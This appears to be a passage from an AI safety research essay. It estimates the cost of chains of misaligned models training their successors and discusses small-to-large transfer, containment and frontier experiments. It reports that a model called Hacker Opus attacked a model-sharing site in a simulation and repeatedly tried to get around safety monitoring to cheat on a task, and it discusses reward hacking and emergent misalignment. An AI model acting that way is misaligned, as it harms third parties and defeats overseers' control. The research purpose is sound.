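A generation costs more when an AI does the research. Chen and colleagues estimate that an automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each adds about $520, so one generation costs roughly $1,500 and 60 generations cost nearly $90,000, before any testing. Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on each model with 32 or 72 billion parameters, which comes to about $8,000 of agent time per model.

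Testing can also use up a budget. To score one model for emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani generated 1,000 answers to each of 56 questions and had two AI judges rate every answer. Doing the same for 60 parents and 60 children would take more than 13 million ratings. Ten answers per question would be enough for many purposes. If a model misbehaves in 20% of its answers, the random error in its score would be about 1.7 percentage points. If generation noise is 5 points, this error raises the total scatter in the children's scores only to 5.3 points. The money saved could pay for more models or a wider choice of questions.

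Frontier developers seldom publish their GPU-hours, so this estimate for a frontier-scale generation assumes a model with 300 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens of text. Training needs about six operations per parameter per token, or 5.4 × 10²⁵ in total. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per GPU, that is 37.5 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $260 million at the list price. A company with its own data centres would pay less. If post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, needs a fifth as much computing, a generation that repeats only that stage would cost about $50 million.

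Light fine-tuning is far cheaper. The best dataset that Claude Sonnet 5 made for an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 had about 2,400 examples. If each had 2,000 tokens and the assumed model trained on it three times, the computation alone would take about 18 GPU-hours, or $125. Real overheads would multiply this figure, but a frontier developer could still easily afford 60 such generations. These generations would not answer the most important questions, because they would leave out the large-scale reinforcement learning in which Hacker Opus learned to misbehave. Chen and colleagues also expect that some of the harder failures will appear only when models work as agents for days, and that observing them reliably will take many long runs. Testing could then cost far more than training.

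### From small models to large ones

Because of these costs, most maps will come from small models. Some evidence suggests that results carry over to larger ones, since the fixes that automated researchers found still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But going from 3 billion parameters to 300 billion would take three increases of that size.

Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. In the 70-billion-parameter runs in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, reward hacking rose, whereas it had fallen in smaller models. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs with self-written training answers, by an average of 22 points, but in only 61% of runs with smaller models. Size therefore seems to have reversed the effect on reward hacking and strengthened the effect on emergent misalignment. However, each set of ten runs came from only two seeded parents, so the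 evidence is thinner than the number of runs suggests. The larger models also trained at a lower learning rate, mostly for more passes through the data, so the training procedure changed along with model size.

Earlier training can matter as much as size. Across the five methods with self-written answers, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it by 0.2 points in the version trained to follow instructions. Results from a small base model could therefore be a poor guide even to a chat model of the same size. Roe and colleagues say their findings, which come from small datasets, single-turn prompts and two model families, may not hold for frontier training.

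The scale of x can change too. Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks need new selections of tasks as models become more capable, because the old tasks become too easy. A score of 0.8 may then mean something different for a large model than for a small one.

Testing a prediction about a large model's map takes only a few generations, which is much less compute than measuring the whole map. Suppose maps from several smaller sizes agree that a parent at 0.8 should have a child at 0.685. The average of four children from a larger parent at 0.8 has a standard error of 0.025. If c had risen from 0.4 to 0.6, which would move the edge to 0.82, that average would be about 0.79, four standard errors above the prediction. Chen and colleagues propose using past models in a related way, by training a forecaster to predict the failures of one generation from what developers knew about the previous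 one.

### Making dangerous models on purpose

Chains that start beyond the edge produce models worse than any the researchers deliberately made. On the cubic map, a parent at 1.2 has a child at about 1.41 and a grandchild at 1.97. A safety limit therefore has to apply to the children as well as the parents. If no model may exceed 1.2 and the researchers leave a margin of two standard deviations of noise, the highest start allowed is about 1.05. They need a rough map to calculate this highest start, which is a reason to begin with mild faults and move outwards in small steps.

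The danger also depends on what the parent can do. A badly misaligned model that only writes number sequences has few ways to cause harm directly, but a parent that does research needs tools, computing power and access to its successor's training. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a simulation in which Hacker Opus found notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to the model-sharing site Hugging Face but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker Opus attacked the site anyway, after confirming that it appeared to be real. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

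Qi and colleagues could study these attacks in simulations, but a succession experiment can't simulate everything because the parent has to train a real child. Whoever runs the experiment would need to cut the training system off from the internet and from the developer's other work, and inspect whatever the parent writes before it reaches any other model.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that unreleased models pose risks through theft and internal use, and recommends that laboratories secure model weights before developing more powerful models. Sixty parents with one child each make 120 models to secure. If the researchers trained add-on matrices for an open model, a thief would need to steal only those small files, because the open model is already public. Deleting the models removes this risk but may make the results impossible to check, because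 a retrained seed model may not behave like the original.

Too much caution about the starts makes the bend hard to detect. If the researchers allow no start above 0.4, the best design for 60 generations estimates c with a standard error of 0.40, which is as large as c itself. About five in six such experiments would find no statistically significant bend, and a developer could mistake that for evidence of a wide basin. The researchers should therefore report the nearest edge that the data do not rule out.

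On frontier models, the scores may also be misleading, as they were for Hacker Opus in tests without a clear grader. After real security incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. A frontier parent that researchers place at 0.4 could be at 0.8, and the map would then be wrong even if every child's score were accurate.

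### Whether to run chains on frontier models

*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an essay that argues for building misaligned models to study, recommends that researchers start with failures they explicitly prompt or train, then gradually reduce that help until failures appear in the kind of training that might produce the next commercial model. Studying succession this way eventually requires frontier models, because only they have the research skills of the parents that matter most. The reversal at 70 billion parameters also shows why small models can't settle the question. Frontier lineages exist whether or not anyone maps them, so if a basin has an edge, it is better to find it in an isolated experiment than in a commercial training run.

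Critics compare this kind of work to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it and risk releasing it by accident. One reply is that many experiments carry no such risk, such as training models against weak overseers and observing their behavior. This reply is convincing for a small model that writes numbers, but much less so for a frontier agent that would attack networks.

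The comparison also fits some experiments better than others. In a discussion of *Three types of model organism*, a reader suggested another type, in which researchers train a model to see whether it can acquire a dangerous ability, and someone replied that this was like gain-of-function research. A succession experiment needs a parent with worse aims or habits, not new abilities. Another participant proposed counting models that lack part of their usual post-training as model organisms, such as versions trained only to be helpful. Developers who already have such models could use them as parents without creating a new hazard, but would have to accept whatever errors those models have.

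Cost is a stronger objection to long frontier chains. At $50 million a generation, a developer might afford three or four generations, too few to map an unknown curve. The same money would pay for more than 6,000 generations of the 35-billion-parameter model above. The developer might also change its training procedure before finishing the chain, and the results would then describe a procedure it no longer used.

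The best use of a budget is to map a wide range of starting points on small models, repeat the maps at several sizes, and run only a few generations on frontier models to test the predictions. Those generations could start from existing checkpoints with moderate errors, well inside the edge the maps predict, and use light fine-tuning first. Full reinforcement learning from a badly misaligned frontier parent is hard to justify until cheaper experiments are done. The case for it is stronger if a developer plans to let a model build its successor with little human checking, because the developer would otherwise be relying on an untested part of the map with a model that has access to real systems.
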